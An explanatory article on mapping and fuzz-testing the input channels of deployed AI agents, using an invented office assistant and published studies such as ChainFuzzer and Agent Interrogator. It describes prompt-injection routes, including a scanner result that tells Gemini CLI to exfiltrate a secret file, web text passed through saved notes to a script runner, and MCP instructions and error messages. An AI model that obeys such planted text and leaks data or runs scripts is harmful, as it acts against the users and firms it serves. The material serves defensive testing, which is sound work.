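# Listing and fuzz-testing the input channels of deployed AI systems

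## Input channels, deployed AI systems and fuzzing

A deployed AI system is a model in use together with the software, tools, stored data and connected services around it. Text reaches the model through many of these parts, and some of it comes from people who have no authority over the system. To test how the system handles malformed or hostile input, a tester has to list the routes by which outside data enters, send many generated inputs through them, and check each run for failures. The last two steps are called fuzz testing, or fuzzing, which software testers have used on conventional programs since the late 1980s.

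Many deployed systems are agents, in which a model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and continues from the results. A tool is a function that the model can request, such as one that fetches a web page. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles the model's input, reads its output and runs the tools.

### An invented office assistant

This section's running example is an invented office assistant for a small firm, made of common parts. A main agent talks with the user. When a question needs looking up, the main agent passes it to a research sub-agent, which has its own context (the text a model receives as input) and sends back a written answer. The main agent may call all eight of the assistant's tools, but the sub-agent may call only three.

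| Tool | What it does | Main agent | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_mail | Returns messages from the user's mailbox | yes | no |
| send_mail | Sends a message from the user's address | yes | no |
| read_calendar | Returns calendar entries | yes | no |
| create_event | Adds an event to the calendar | yes | no |
| search_files | Returns matching text from the firm's files | yes | yes |
| fetch_page | Downloads a web page and returns its text | yes | yes |
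| write_note | Saves a note for later | yes | yes |
| run_script | Runs a script and returns its output | yes | no |

The harness copies the notes into the main agent's context whenever a new session starts, so a sentence the sub-agent saved on Monday is in the main agent's input on Thursday. This makes the notes a shared store, meaning a file, database, index or memory that one step writes and a later step reads.

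### One agent turn

Suppose the user asks the assistant to book the meeting that a supplier proposed by mail this morning. The turn runs from the user's request to the assistant's reply.

The harness first assembles the context from the firm's standing instructions, the saved notes, the user's message and the tool schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of each tool's name, purpose and parameters. InfoQ (2026) describes how the harness for OpenAI's coding agent Codex packs its parts into a single JSON object (a common text format for structured data) and sends it to the model. Outside data can be in the context before any tool has run. It can come from the user's message, from notes into which an earlier session copied something from a web page, or from a tool schema that a third party wrote.

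According to OpenAI, the model then outputs either a final response to the user or a request for a tool call. Here it outputs a structured request to call read_mail. Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet, because "the model never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). Other code carries out the request.

The harness has to parse the model's tool request. According to *Handle tool calls*, a request in Anthropic's interface contains the tool's name, an identifier that pairs it with the later result, and an input object that follows the tool's schema. The calendar tool in Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent*, for example, takes nested objects, arrays and optional fields. The model's output is now input to ordinary software, and text from a stranger's email can pass through the model into an event title, a file name or a script. If the receiving code mishandles an unusual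 value, that is an ordinary software bug, regardless of how the model interpreted the text.

Next the harness runs read_mail and appends the result to the context. This is the largest opening in the example, because the context now contains the supplier's words and every other message the call returned, alongside the user's request. The model runs again on the longer context. It may request read_calendar to find a free hour, and calendar entries can contain text from outsiders who sent invitations. It may then request create_event. Finally, it writes a reply and the turn ends.

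A real turn can include hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and each result may bring in more outside data. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which an agent's actions change the environment it observes next. An early mistake may therefore not surface until many steps later. To find it, testers need a trace, which is the ordered record of the tool calls in one run, with their arguments and results.

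### Channels, trust boundaries and sinks

An input channel is any route by which outside data can reach the model or the code that acts on its output. Examples include the assistant's chat box, mail, calendar entries, files, web pages, notes, script output, tool schemas and error messages from failing tools. The chat box gets most of the attention because people can see it, but it is the channel where authorized users are supposed to give instructions. A test that covers only the chat box misses every channel whose contents the assistant should treat only as information.

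Data crosses a trust boundary when it passes from a source the system's owner does not control into a part of the system that acts with the owner's or the user's authority. Conventional testers use these boundaries to decide what to test first. Code that handles files from the public should be fuzzed before code that reads a settings file only an administrator can edit. By the same reasoning, testers of the assistant should fuzz incoming mail and web pages before the firm's own standing instructions.

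A sink is an operation that does damage if outsiders control its arguments. The assistant's run_script is clearly a sink. So is send_mail, because whoever controls the recipient and the body can send data out of the firm.

In prompt injection, someone puts text into an input channel and the model follows it as an instruction, although its source has no authority to give one. In *VeriGrey*, a paper on automated testing of agents, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) distinguish direct injection, where the attacker types into the prompt, from indirect injection, where the attacker leaves the text in a web page, an email or a code repository for a tool to pick up. They also list third-party tools and add-ons as places of attack, along with the agent's stored memory, where an instruction can affect later sessions.

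Zhang and colleagues give an example of how a channel and a sink combine. A programmer connects Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to a security scanner on someone else's server. For a while the scanner returns ordinary warnings. Then one result contains an instruction to read a secret file and request a web address that includes the file's contents. Gemini CLI treated this blunt instruction as suspicious and ignored it, but a different wording might still work. Zhang and colleagues built their tool to search for variants that the agent follows.

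The example also bears on how the office assistant divides its tools. The sub-agent, which reads the open web, has neither send_mail nor run_script, but it could still leak data. It could read a private file with search_files and put the contents into a web address requested with fetch_page, which makes fetch_page both an input channel and a sink. The sub-agent also has write_note, so an instruction from a web page could pass into a note and from there into the main agent's context in a later session. The instruction would then reach a model that can call all eight tools, without anyone having typed anything unusual into the chat box.

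### How fuzzing works

Classical fuzzing is easiest to follow on a conventional program, say one that reads calendar files.

1. The tester supplies one or more seeds, which are starting inputs and usually valid ones. Zalewski, in *american fuzzy lop*, the manual of the fuzzer known as AFL, recommends small files, ideally under 1 kB, and more than one only if they differ in function. Fifty holiday photographs are no better than one for testing an image library.
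2. The fuzzer mutates a seed. It may flip some bits, replace a number with the largest value that fits, or delete a block and duplicate another. Some fuzzers do without seeds and generate inputs from scratch.
3. The fuzzer executes the program on each variant, often hundreds of times a second.
4. An oracle, the rule or procedure that decides whether a run failed, sorts the results. The simplest oracle counts a crash or a hang (a run that never seems to finish) as a failure and everything else as a pass.
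5. With coverage feedback, the fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input exercised. A variant that reached something new becomes a seed, and the loop goes back to mutation.

The first four steps make a black-box fuzzer, which works from inputs and outputs alone. A greybox fuzzer adds the fifth, which requires instrumentation (extra code that records what happens inside the program during a run). AFL records transitions between blocks of code and roughly how often each occurs, so an input that makes a loop run forty times instead of once also counts as new. A greybox fuzzer can keep an input that got halfway to a rare combination of bytes and mutate it, whereas a black-box fuzzer has to find the whole combination in one go.

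Useful test inputs tend to be nearly valid. If a calendar program rejects a file at the first line, the code that handles the rest of the file isn't tested. Checksums are a common obstacle. A random change to the file makes the stored checksum wrong, so the program rejects the file and the fuzzer rarely gets past the check. Zalewski suggests disabling the check during testing or using a small extra program to repair the file after each mutation.

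A fuzzing oracle can detect more than ordinary crashes. Zalewski suggests making the program abort deliberately when some property fails, for instance when a compression library cannot restore a file it has just compressed, or when two arithmetic libraries disagree about the same calculation. The fuzzer still detects only a crash, but that crash now indicates a wrong answer. Agent tests need a similar check, because an assistant can mail a contract to a stranger without crashing.

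Greybox testing of agents also has to record something other than which branches execute, because the harness runs much the same code whatever the model does. Zhang and colleagues record the sequence of tool calls.

### From line noise to OSS-Fuzz

Random testing goes back to the 1950s, when programmers fed discarded punched cards to their programs. The name "fuzz" came later, from a project in Barton Miller's graduate course on operating systems. The fuzz-testing page of the University of Wisconsin-Madison dates the assignment to the autumn of 1988. The idea came during a storm, when one of the researchers was working from home over a telephone line and the rain put stray characters on the line that kept crashing basic programs.

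In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested 88 utilities on seven versions of Unix by feeding them random characters. They wrote one program to generate the characters and another to pass them to interactive software as if someone were typing. On the six systems where they tested more than one utility, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. Their oracle was deliberately coarse, and a program passed if it ended normally, whatever it had printed. This made the test easy to run and the failures hard to dispute, but it meant the test couldn't detect wrong output. *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) repeated the study with the same basic technique, and many utilities still crashed.

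Fuzzers began using code coverage later. AFL++'s *Historical Notes* trace AFL chiefly to Tavis Ormandy's 2007 experiments, in which he used coverage measurements to pick the best test cases from a large collection as starting points for fuzzing. Zalewski released AFL in November 2013 with coverage feedback built into the fuzzing loop. Its volunteer-maintained successor, AFL++, is still widely used.

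In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026), Miller's own group measured how much the feedback adds. The study tested ten Linux utilities, each in its standard version and in a version that an AI coding agent had written from the documentation. Classic black-box fuzzing found 7 crashes and 4 hangs. AFL++ found 10 crashes and 7 hangs, including all 4 of the black-box hangs. The two methods had no crashes in common, partly because 3 of the black-box crashes were in a program for which the study gives no AFL++ results. AFL++ had the chance to find the other 4 but missed them. Ten small programs are a weak basis for a general ranking, but they are enough to show that the simpler black-box method is still worth running.

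The same study shows that even a crash-or-hang oracle can require considerable judgement. Some apparent hangs were programs waiting for more input. One calculator interpreted a few random letters as a huge exponent and would eventually have finished the computation, given enough memory. Random input to a command shell can also start other programs or even reboot the machine, so Shafique and colleagues ran such targets inside containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer. An assistant with run_script among its tools poses a similar risk, because random input could lead it to run scripts.

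In December 2016, Google announced OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Serebryany, one of the Google engineers behind it, gives Heartbleed as a reason for starting the service in the talk *OSS-Fuzz*. Heartbleed, made public in 2014, was a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read data from the memory of web servers. OSS-Fuzz pairs fuzzers with sanitizers, which are checks that turn silent memory errors into visible crashes. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) reported that the service had found 150 bugs and was running about 4 trillion test cases a week. It caught one memory error in a font library a few hours after the faulty change, and the maintainer fixed it within the day. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, the service had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects.

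The service is still running. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, announced that an AI agent now drafts repairs for some of the flaws the service finds, and they put the rate of false alarms near zero. This is Google's figure for its own product, but it is plausible because a maintainer can usually reproduce the crash by running the program again on the saved input. When the system being tested is an AI agent, the same input may cause a failure on one run and not on the next.

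## Listing the input channels from code and configuration

Before generating test inputs, a tester needs a list of the places to put them. A tester who can read the system's code and settings can build that list in two ways. One is to trace each part of the context that the model receives back to the people who could have written it. The other is to start from the sinks and work back to the data that can reach them. Each search can find channels that the other misses, so both are worth doing.

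### Tracing the context back to its sources

The tester first logs the exact input that the harness sends at every model call. The conversation shown on screen can't replace this log, because it omits anything the harness adds without displaying it. For the office assistant, the log also has to cover the sub-agent's calls. A few ordinary tasks, such as booking a meeting and looking up a price on the web, are enough to start with.

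Next, the tester splits each logged context into pieces and, for each piece, finds the code that added it and where that code read it from. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) provides a workable unit for this, the input, which it defines as any discrete piece of information that enters the context, including text the agent itself generated. It gives every input one or more sources. For example, the sub-agent's answer about a price is a single input, but its sources may be two web pages and an old invoice.

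For mixed pieces like this, *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), a paper on prompt injections that persist in always-on agents, provides a rule: derived text carries the source labels of everything that went into it. If the agent makes a summary b from pieces a₁ and a₂, then Π(b) = Π(a₁) ∪ Π(a₂), where Π is the set of source labels. Paraphrasing never removes a label, so when the assistant condenses a supplier's email into a note, the supplier counts as one of the note's writers. Applied strictly, the rule soon lists outsiders as writers of almost everything, but in an inventory this only means running some extra tests.

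A log covers only what happened in the logged runs. It includes a tool's error message only if the tool failed, and notes only if some existed. The tester therefore also has to read the code that assembles the context and look for branches that no logged run took.

In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) combined both steps for 12 agent harnesses, including Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the personal assistant OpenClaw. Their tool, CORA, uses a language model to help list the context sources from the harness's code. It then sets up each source and the conditions under which it loads, and runs the harness to confirm that its text reaches the model's context. Li and colleagues reported 282 sources that were open to their attacks, more than 23 per harness on average. Some of the sources they describe are easy to overlook, such as memory files in several directories,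 the names in a directory tree, and recent Git commit messages.

Installed skills show why reading the code and configuration matters, instead of relying on logs. A skill is an instruction file for a particular task. The harness first loads only its name and description, then adds the body if the agent decides to use the skill. If the agent doesn't use the skill in a run, the log will contain only its name and a harmless one-sentence description, even though the body may be long and written by a stranger.

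*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* also works as a checklist for this reading. Besides memory, skills and tool schemas, it lists plugins, configuration, environment variables, the clipboard, contact entries and summaries of earlier conversation. Images and audio need a separate check because the log stores them as encoded data, which a text search misses. Users may upload them or tools may return them. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) includes such multimodal inputs in its catalogue of ways to manipulate an agent.

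Many frameworks describe an agent in a configuration file, but the file leaves out much of the agent. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), a paper on a formal language for composing agents, tested a checker that warns of faults in agents. When the checker read only configuration files, 54% of its warnings were correct, compared with 96% when it also read the Python code. For CrewAI, a framework whose users define tools entirely in Python, the figure rose from 5% to 100%. These figures measure false alarms, not missed channels, but information missing from the file would cause both.

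### What to record about each channel

Each channel gets a row in the inventory, with at least four fields.

- **Writer.** The useful entry is the least trusted person who could get text into the channel. Most of the firm's files come from staff, but staff also save documents that suppliers send, so the entry for the file store is "suppliers".
- **Format.** This covers both what arrives and what the intervening code does to it. An email arrives with headers, HTML and attachments, and read_mail may pass on only the plain text. A test input has to survive that conversion to reach the model.
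- **Persistence.** Li and colleagues distinguish sources that apply to a single session, to one project, or to everything a user does on the machine. They also record whether the harness reads a source only at launch or can pick it up during a run.
- **Sinks in reach.** These are the sinks available to the agent whose context the text enters, plus any that a later reader of a shared store can call.

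Li and colleagues' work suggests that the list should also record the role under which text enters. Model providers label each message in the context with a role, and they train models to prefer instructions from higher roles when instructions conflict. OpenAI's five roles, from most to least trusted, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Text can gain a higher role by moving between sources. For example, a sentence from a web page enters as a tool result, but if the sub-agent saves it as a note, it may come back in the same message as the firm's own instructions. Li and colleagues built working attacks on all 12 harnesses by moving text into a higher role or into a source that lasts longer.

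It also helps to note the evidence for each row. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks to agents that work on files, specifies what counts as proof that a planted text reached the agent. For stored memory, the proof is either a record that the harness retrieved or loaded the entry, or the entry itself in the assembled context. A row without such evidence is still a guess based on reading the code.

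### External servers and the Model Context Protocol

Many agents get some of their tools from other people's servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface for finding and calling tools. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) divides an MCP interaction into three phases. First, the user registers a server, and the agent's host software fetches the descriptions of its tools. The model then picks a tool, and the host calls it on the server. Finally, the server returns a free-form result. Outside text enters both at registration and with the result, so a server can influence the model before any of its tools are called.

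A server belongs in the inventory twice, once as a source of text for the model and once as a recipient of the model's output. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that the model takes in the tool descriptions as trusted context, and that the server behind them is code that can have ordinary software flaws.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, the server supplies each tool's name, description and parameter schema. The set of tools may change. Servers can announce changes, but a client may use a stored copy of the list for as long as the server allows. An inventory should therefore contain a dated copy of the descriptions the agent received.

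Servers can also attach annotations, such as a flag marking a tool as read-only. Every annotation is a hint, and clients must not trust it unless they trust the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tester who removes all "read-only" tools from the list of sinks relies on the server's operator to have described them honestly.

Besides text, a tool may return images, audio, structured data, embedded documents or links to further resources, and the linked resources do not have to appear in the server's resource list. Error messages can also enter the context. When a call fails, for example because a date is in the past, the specification recommends passing the error message to the model so that it can correct the call. The server's operator can put any text in that message.

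The tool list omits several MCP channels. A server's reply to the optional discovery call in Model Context Protocol (2026) can include free text labelled "instructions". The documentation of Model Context Protocol's C# library suggests that clients might include this text in a system prompt, which would put third-party text in the most trusted role. Servers can also offer resources and ready-made prompts, as Model Context Protocol's overview explains. A server may also interrupt a tool call to request information from the user, with the server's operator writing the question and receiving the answer. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, treats these dialogs and approval prompts as a separate attack surface.

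Deprecated features also need checking, because they may still work. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates sampling, which lets a server have the client's model generate text, but sampling still works during a transition of at least twelve months.

The July release also made passing data between tools part of normal operation. MCP no longer keeps sessions, so a server that has to remember a shopping basket returns an identifier, and the model passes it back in the next call. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends this over hidden session state because the model can see the identifier. This matters to a tester because the model now writes an argument whose value the server chose. A server can also have the client copy chosen arguments into the headers of the web request, where gateways and firewalls read them.

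### The office assistant's inventory

To cover these cases, suppose the firm has connected its assistant to a travel-booking server through MCP and installed a skill for writing quotations. Only the main agent can use the server or the skill. In the table, "all" means run_script, send_mail, fetch_page, create_event and the travel server's booking tool. The last column shows whether a tester would find the channel from a list of tools and their descriptions.

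| Channel | Least trusted writer | Format | Lasts | Sinks in reach | In the tool list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The firm's administrator | Text | Until edited | All | No |
| User's message | The user | Text | Session | All | No |
| Files uploaded to the chat | Whoever made the file | Documents, images, audio | Session | All | No |
| Mail | Anyone with the user's address | Text, HTML, attachments | Until deleted | All | Yes |
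| Calendar entries | Anyone who can send an invitation | Short fields and free text | Until deleted | All | Yes |
| The firm's files | Suppliers whose documents staff saved | Extracted text | Until deleted | All | Yes |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or comment there | Text taken from HTML | Session, longer if noted | All | Yes |
| Script output | Whoever wrote the data the script reads | Text | Session | All | Yes |
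| Error messages | A failing tool or remote server | Text, often quoting the input | Session | All | No |
| Saved notes | Anyone whose text either agent has read | Text | Across sessions | All | Only the writing |
| Task given to the sub-agent | Anyone whose text the main agent has read | Text | Session | fetch_page; the rest through its answer or a note | No |
| Sub-agent's answer | Anyone whose page or file it read | Text | Session | All | No |
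| Built-in tool schemas | The firm's developer | JSON | Until updated | All | Yes |
| Travel server's tool schemas | The server's operator | JSON with free text | Until the server changes them | All | Yes |
| Travel server's instructions | The server's operator | Text | Until the server changes them | All | No |
| Travel server's results | Hotels whose text the server passes on | Text, images, links | Session | All | Yes |
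| Quotation skill | The skill's author | Text file, possibly with scripts | Until removed | All | No |

A list of tools would reveal eight of the 17 channels and half of a ninth. The worst case is the notes, which the assistant has no tool for reading. Someone looking only at the tools would classify write_note as an output and overlook the notes as an input. When the code is unavailable, people usually ask the agent which tools it has, but this would leave similar gaps.

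Almost every row has "all" in the "sinks" column because one agent reads every input and can call every tool. Dividing the tools differently would change the column more than any rewording of the instructions.

### Working backwards from the sinks

Starting from the sinks focuses the tester on text that can do harm. The most detailed published procedure is *ChainFuzzer*, which takes the tools' interfaces, descriptions and source code and produces chains of tool calls that end in a dangerous operation. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) tested it on 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total.

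ChainFuzzer starts with a list of library calls that run a shell command, execute code, request a network address, render a template or query a database. For each tool that contains such a call, it traces the data flow backwards from the call's argument, through assignments and intermediate variables. It marks the tool as a sink only if the tool's inputs can influence that argument. This process identified 199 sink tools.

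Three versions of run_script show what the rule does. The first passes its input straight to the command line, so the rule marks the tool. The second overwrites the input with a fixed command, which breaks the data flow, so the rule drops the tool. The third checks the input against a list of permitted scripts before running it. The tool stays marked because the data flow is intact, although the check may make it safe. Cui (2026) uses three similar cases in the preprint *Beyond Predefined Sinks* and argues for recording such guards next to the sink. Of 22 sensitive behaviours that Cui reproduced, 20 were adequately guarded under the tested conditions, one was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure.

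The catalogue also has to suit the system. ChainFuzzer's five categories don't include sending mail, so on the office assistant the rule would mark run_script and probably fetch_page but could miss send_mail. Before tracing anything, a tester should add every operation that would harm this system's owner.

From each sink tool, ChainFuzzer then works upstream and connects tools by two rules:

- **Direct dependency.** A field that one tool returns can serve as another tool's parameter. A search tool returns a web address, for example, and a download tool takes one. The value may also sit inside a larger returned object.
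- **Dependency through a shared store.** One tool writes content to a file or database, and another later reads or executes it. The two calls may be far apart, and nothing in their parameters need match.

In Wu and colleagues' main example, an agent searches the web for a software patch, downloads it, saves it to a file and runs the file. Each step makes sense for the task, but the combination is dangerous because it turns a stranger's text into running code. Earlier methods such as AgentFuzz concentrate on a single tool call and tend to miss such combinations.

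The two rules deliberately produce too many connections, since many tools accept any string. A language model then reviews each candidate chain and discards those that no agent would plausibly follow for a realistic task. For example, it would discard a chain that summarizes a document and then uses the summary to create a database index. The review left 2,388 candidate chains, about 12 for each sink tool.

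To check the chains, Wu and colleagues drew ten from each application and compared every link with the code. Of 740 links, 714 were real, a precision of 96.49%. A chain counted as correct only if all its links were real, and 183 of the 200 chains (91.50%) met that standard. The 26 wrong links were all in the other 17 chains. Because each application contributed ten chains regardless of how many it had, 91.50% is closer to an average across applications than to an estimate for all the chains.

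### From a listed chain to a reachable one

A chain found in the code may not run in practice, because the model may skip a step, call a different tool or stop to request approval. ChainFuzzer therefore tries to make the agent carry out each chain before testing it for flaws.

A language model first writes a user request that describes the chain step by step. The agent runs, and ChainFuzzer records a trace that also includes the agent's reasoning and whether each call succeeded. A language model compares this trace with the intended chain, identifies where the run went wrong, and changes only that part of the request. On the office assistant, a request to find a saved script and run it might fail because the agent passed run_script the file's name when the tool expected its contents. The language model would then add a clause to the request saying to pass the contents. The cycle ends when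 five runs in a row complete the chain or the budget runs out.

In ten runs of each of the 200 sampled chains, the original requests completed the whole chain 27.05% of the time and the repaired requests 95.45%. The share of chains with a request that worked five times out of five rose from 9.50% to 92.50%. Without the repair, a tester would have tried most of the chains once or twice, seen them fail and wrongly concluded that the agent could not follow them.

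"Reachable" here means only that the agent can carry out the chain when a cooperative user gives it detailed instructions, as the repaired request does. It doesn't mean that an outsider could achieve the same with an email. The test can also miss reachable chains, because 175 of the 2,388 chains across all 20 applications never got a reliable request and remain untested.

Wu and colleagues then placed test content on the working chains and watched for an unsafe effect at the sink. They also varied the inputs, because a model sometimes refuses an input that the tools behind it would have accepted, which can hide flaws in those tools. They confirmed 365 distinct vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, 302 of which required several tools. ChainFuzzer found 63 vulnerabilities with chain extraction switched off and 96 with prompt repair switched off. The study ran for 68 hours and used about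 121 million tokens (the units of text that models process), an average of about 3.4 hours and 6 million tokens per application.

The hostile text came from the user in 225 of the 365 cases, and from outside content such as a web page or a stored file in the other 140. A malicious user is a serious threat to an agent that a company hosts for the public. In the office assistant, though, the user is an employee who already has permission to run scripts, so the 140 cases involving outside content are the better guide.

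### How many channels and chains go missing

Wu and colleagues measured only precision, the share of listed chains that are real. Precision doesn't indicate recall, the share of real chains that are listed, because a method could score 100% on precision by listing one obvious chain per application.

The method probably has gaps. Its filter removes chains that would be implausible in a realistic task, but an attacker can make an agent do things that no realistic task requires. The published catalogue of dangerous calls lists only Python libraries, but according to Li and colleagues, OpenClaw, one of the 20 applications, is written in TypeScript. The linking rules connect tools only to other tools. In the office assistant, the harness rather than a tool reads the notes back, so the shared-store rule as described would miss the route from a web page through the notes to run_script.

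Static analysis, which reads code without running it, can miss paths through an agent's code because frameworks often look up the function behind a tool only while the program is running. The analysis in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) could not resolve such lookups in the popular framework LangChain, so its results omitted the corresponding paths. According to the paper, when an agent chooses its next tool in a loop, it is also usually impossible to tell from the code alone which tool brought in the malicious data.

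In 67 agent repositories, Cui's analyser flagged 23,866 sensitive operations and found evidence of a link from an input source for 41.15% of them. The other 58.85% include both operations that no outside data can reach and operations whose link the analyser missed, and the count does not separate the two. The analyser probably missed some real links, because it mostly follows values locally, while tool wrappers, functions registered at run time and remote MCP tools hide the connections between parts.

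Recall figures come from tests with known answers. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares two systems for tracking information flow in agents on 400 constructed scenarios, half of which contain a real flow. Overall, the paper's own system, NeuroTaint, detected 187 of the 200 flows, and FIDES detected 108. The difference was greatest for flows that cross from one session or agent to another, where NeuroTaint found 28 of 30 and FIDES 5. FIDES therefore found over half of all flows but missed most of the kind that passes through the office assistant's notes. The scenarios come from the same paper as NeuroTaint, and neither system's figures transfer to ChainFuzzer, which uses another method on other software.

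Running a second analyser helps only if it works differently from the first, because two tools that both fail on run-time lookups will miss the same chains. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists several analysers, including AgentRaft, which builds call graphs across tools to detect excessive data exposure, and Agent Audit, which also parses configuration and checks privileges.

A tester can roughly estimate the inventory's recall by having a colleague add a few harmless channels and data paths to a test copy of the system without revealing where. These might include a marked sentence in a calendar invitation, a new memory file, or a tool that passes a value on through the notes. The tester then repeats the inventory and counts how many of the additions turn up. The tester can also check the logged contexts, since any text in them not covered by a row of the inventory came from a channel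 the tester missed.

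## Listing the input channels from outside the system

A tester who cannot read the code has no log of what the harness sends to the model. Outside testing firms are often in this position, as are companies that rent their assistant from a supplier. They can still read what the supplier publishes, watch what the system does and ask the agent what it can do. The tester then has to confirm these leads by experiment.

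### Documents, traffic and side effects

How much an outsider can observe depends on the product. *AgentTrace* (2026), a paper on identifying the model inside an agent, assumes that the outsider sees each tool call's arguments, whether the call succeeded and the type of any error, but not the model's private reasoning. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) assumes that only the agent's final replies are visible. The office assistant falls between the two, because its users also see new calendar events and sent mail.

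Product documentation and settings pages are the easiest place to start. Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon*, an account of mapping public agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, suggests what to look for: the outside services an agent connects to, the operations available on each, the documents the agent draws on, and whether any of these require a login. For tools connected through MCP, Zenity Labs' *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It* points out that public registries list many servers and sometimes their tools. Testers whose permission covers a server can also request its tool list directly and compare it with what the agent reports.

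*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) provides a checklist of 13 capability families for general-purpose assistants, including web search, code execution, file editing, image input, MCP, and memory of past chats. It searched the system prompts of commercial products for these families and found 12 of the 13 described in the prompts of each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The study did not confirm that the described capabilities were deployed, but a tester can ask about each family by name.

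Documentation may also omit new features. Willison (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* that he could find no documentation for several new abilities of ChatGPT. He noticed one by accident when ChatGPT's visible activity record mentioned a tool for downloading files while it was answering a question about air quality. He asked ChatGPT about the tool and received a description with its parameters. He then had it download a file from a server whose logs he could read, and the request appeared in them.

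### Questioning the agent

Asking a system directly can produce a surprisingly full list of its tools. *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* (Willison, 2026) reports that two questions to Meta's chat assistant returned descriptions of 16 tools, which a Meta employee later confirmed. The tools included one for starting sub-agents and one for linking outside mail and calendar accounts.

An agent without a chat box may answer questions through another channel. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, an agent that handled a customer-support inbox answered an email by listing its tools, including some internal to the platform.

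*Interrogators* (2025), a SANS Institute study by Michael Samson, is the most systematic published test of questioning. It introduced Agent Interrogator, an open-source program that uses a language model (GPT-4.1 in the study) to question the target and interpret its replies. The program first identifies the agent's broad capabilities, then looks for the specific tools behind each one. With the office assistant, the first stage might identify "handles email" as a capability, and further questions about email should then reveal read_mail and send_mail with their parameters.

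Samson tested the program by running it 20 times against each of three versions of the Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent, a deliberately insecure banking agent.

| Version of the banking agent | Result over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline with two tools | Each tool found in 19 runs |
| Extended with Gmail tools from an MCP server | First nine tools found in every run; later ones in as few as 75%, 55% and 45% |
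| Control without tools | No invented tools in any run |

The extended version shows an advantage of questioning an agent over reading its prompt files. The agent's hard-coded prompts did not document the Gmail tools, yet SANS Institute reports that the program found them all in its best runs. A tester who runs the program only once has at most a 45% chance of finding the tool for replying to an email.

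The control result is encouraging, but 20 runs without an invented tool are still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The control also had no tools, so it does not show how often an agent with eight real tools would invent a plausible ninth. The program did record some garbled entries, such as a malformed version of a transaction tool's name in 3 of 20 runs.

The study attributes the falling detection rates to a cap of five rounds of questioning, which limits the cost of model calls but is too low to cover a long tool list. The program also does not question other agents it finds behind a tool. On the office assistant, it could report a research sub-agent but miss that sub-agent's access to search_files, fetch_page and write_note. The tester can ask the main agent to pass questions on, but the answers then go through two models, either of which may leave something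 out.

According to its project page, version 0.2.0 of *Agent Interrogator* merges repeated descriptions of the same tool and lets testers compare results across runs. It also stops once a round adds nothing new, so one vague answer could end a run early. The sample configuration still sets the cap at five, and the page still lists questioning agents that sit behind other agents as future work.

### How much repetition helps

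If one run finds a tool with probability p, and the runs are independent, then the probability that n runs find it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For the tool found in 45% of runs, five runs give 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%. The same calculation for the other two rates gives these figures:

| Found in one run | Found at least once in three runs | In five runs | Runs needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
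| 75% | 98% | Over 99% | 4 |
| 55% | 91% | 98% | 6 |
| 45% | 83% | 95% | 8 |

The 45% is an estimate from 9 successes in 20 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 66%. If the true rate were 26%, five runs would find the tool only 78% of the time.

A larger problem is that the formula treats every run as an independent draw, although all the runs share the same cap. The program finds a tool only if the agent mentions it within five rounds. The agent may mention the tools in much the same order in every run, because the harness usually presents them to the model in a fixed order. If an agent always reaches a certain tool in the sixth round, no number of five-round runs will find it.

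The outcome did vary between runs on Samson's extended agent, since otherwise the email-reply tool would have turned up in all 20 runs or in none. A tester who applies the 45% to a different agent can't assume that its outcome also varies. Suppose the new agent follows a fixed order, and there is a 45% chance that this order puts the tool within the first five rounds. Five runs would then all find the tool or all miss it, so the probability of finding it would still be 45%, not 95%.

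The cap also makes the results for different tools in a run depend on each other, since a round spent on one tool is not available for another. Multiplying the three lower rates suggests that 19% of runs would find all three tools, but the actual share could be anywhere from 0 to 45%. The baseline agent missed each of its two tools in one run of 20, and both misses were in the same run, which Samson attributes to a transient error. If the misses were unrelated, a run would miss both tools about once in 400.

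A tester should therefore vary the runs as well as repeat them, for example by starting one with questions about mail and another with questions about files. Recording the round in which each tool first appeared also helps, because if new tools are still turning up in the last permitted round, the cap is too low. Each run needs a new session with the agent's memory cleared, because the office assistant could save its answers as a note and repeat them in the next run.

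### Incomplete and false answers

More rounds cannot reveal tools that the model has no information about. Some systems have too many tools to describe in the context, so they give the model a search function. In one set-up of *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark with large collections of tools, the prompt describes only a function that retrieves the tools most relevant to a query. An agent like this could accurately list one tool while having access to hundreds. The tester has to request a range of specific tasks so that the search function retrieves different tools each time.

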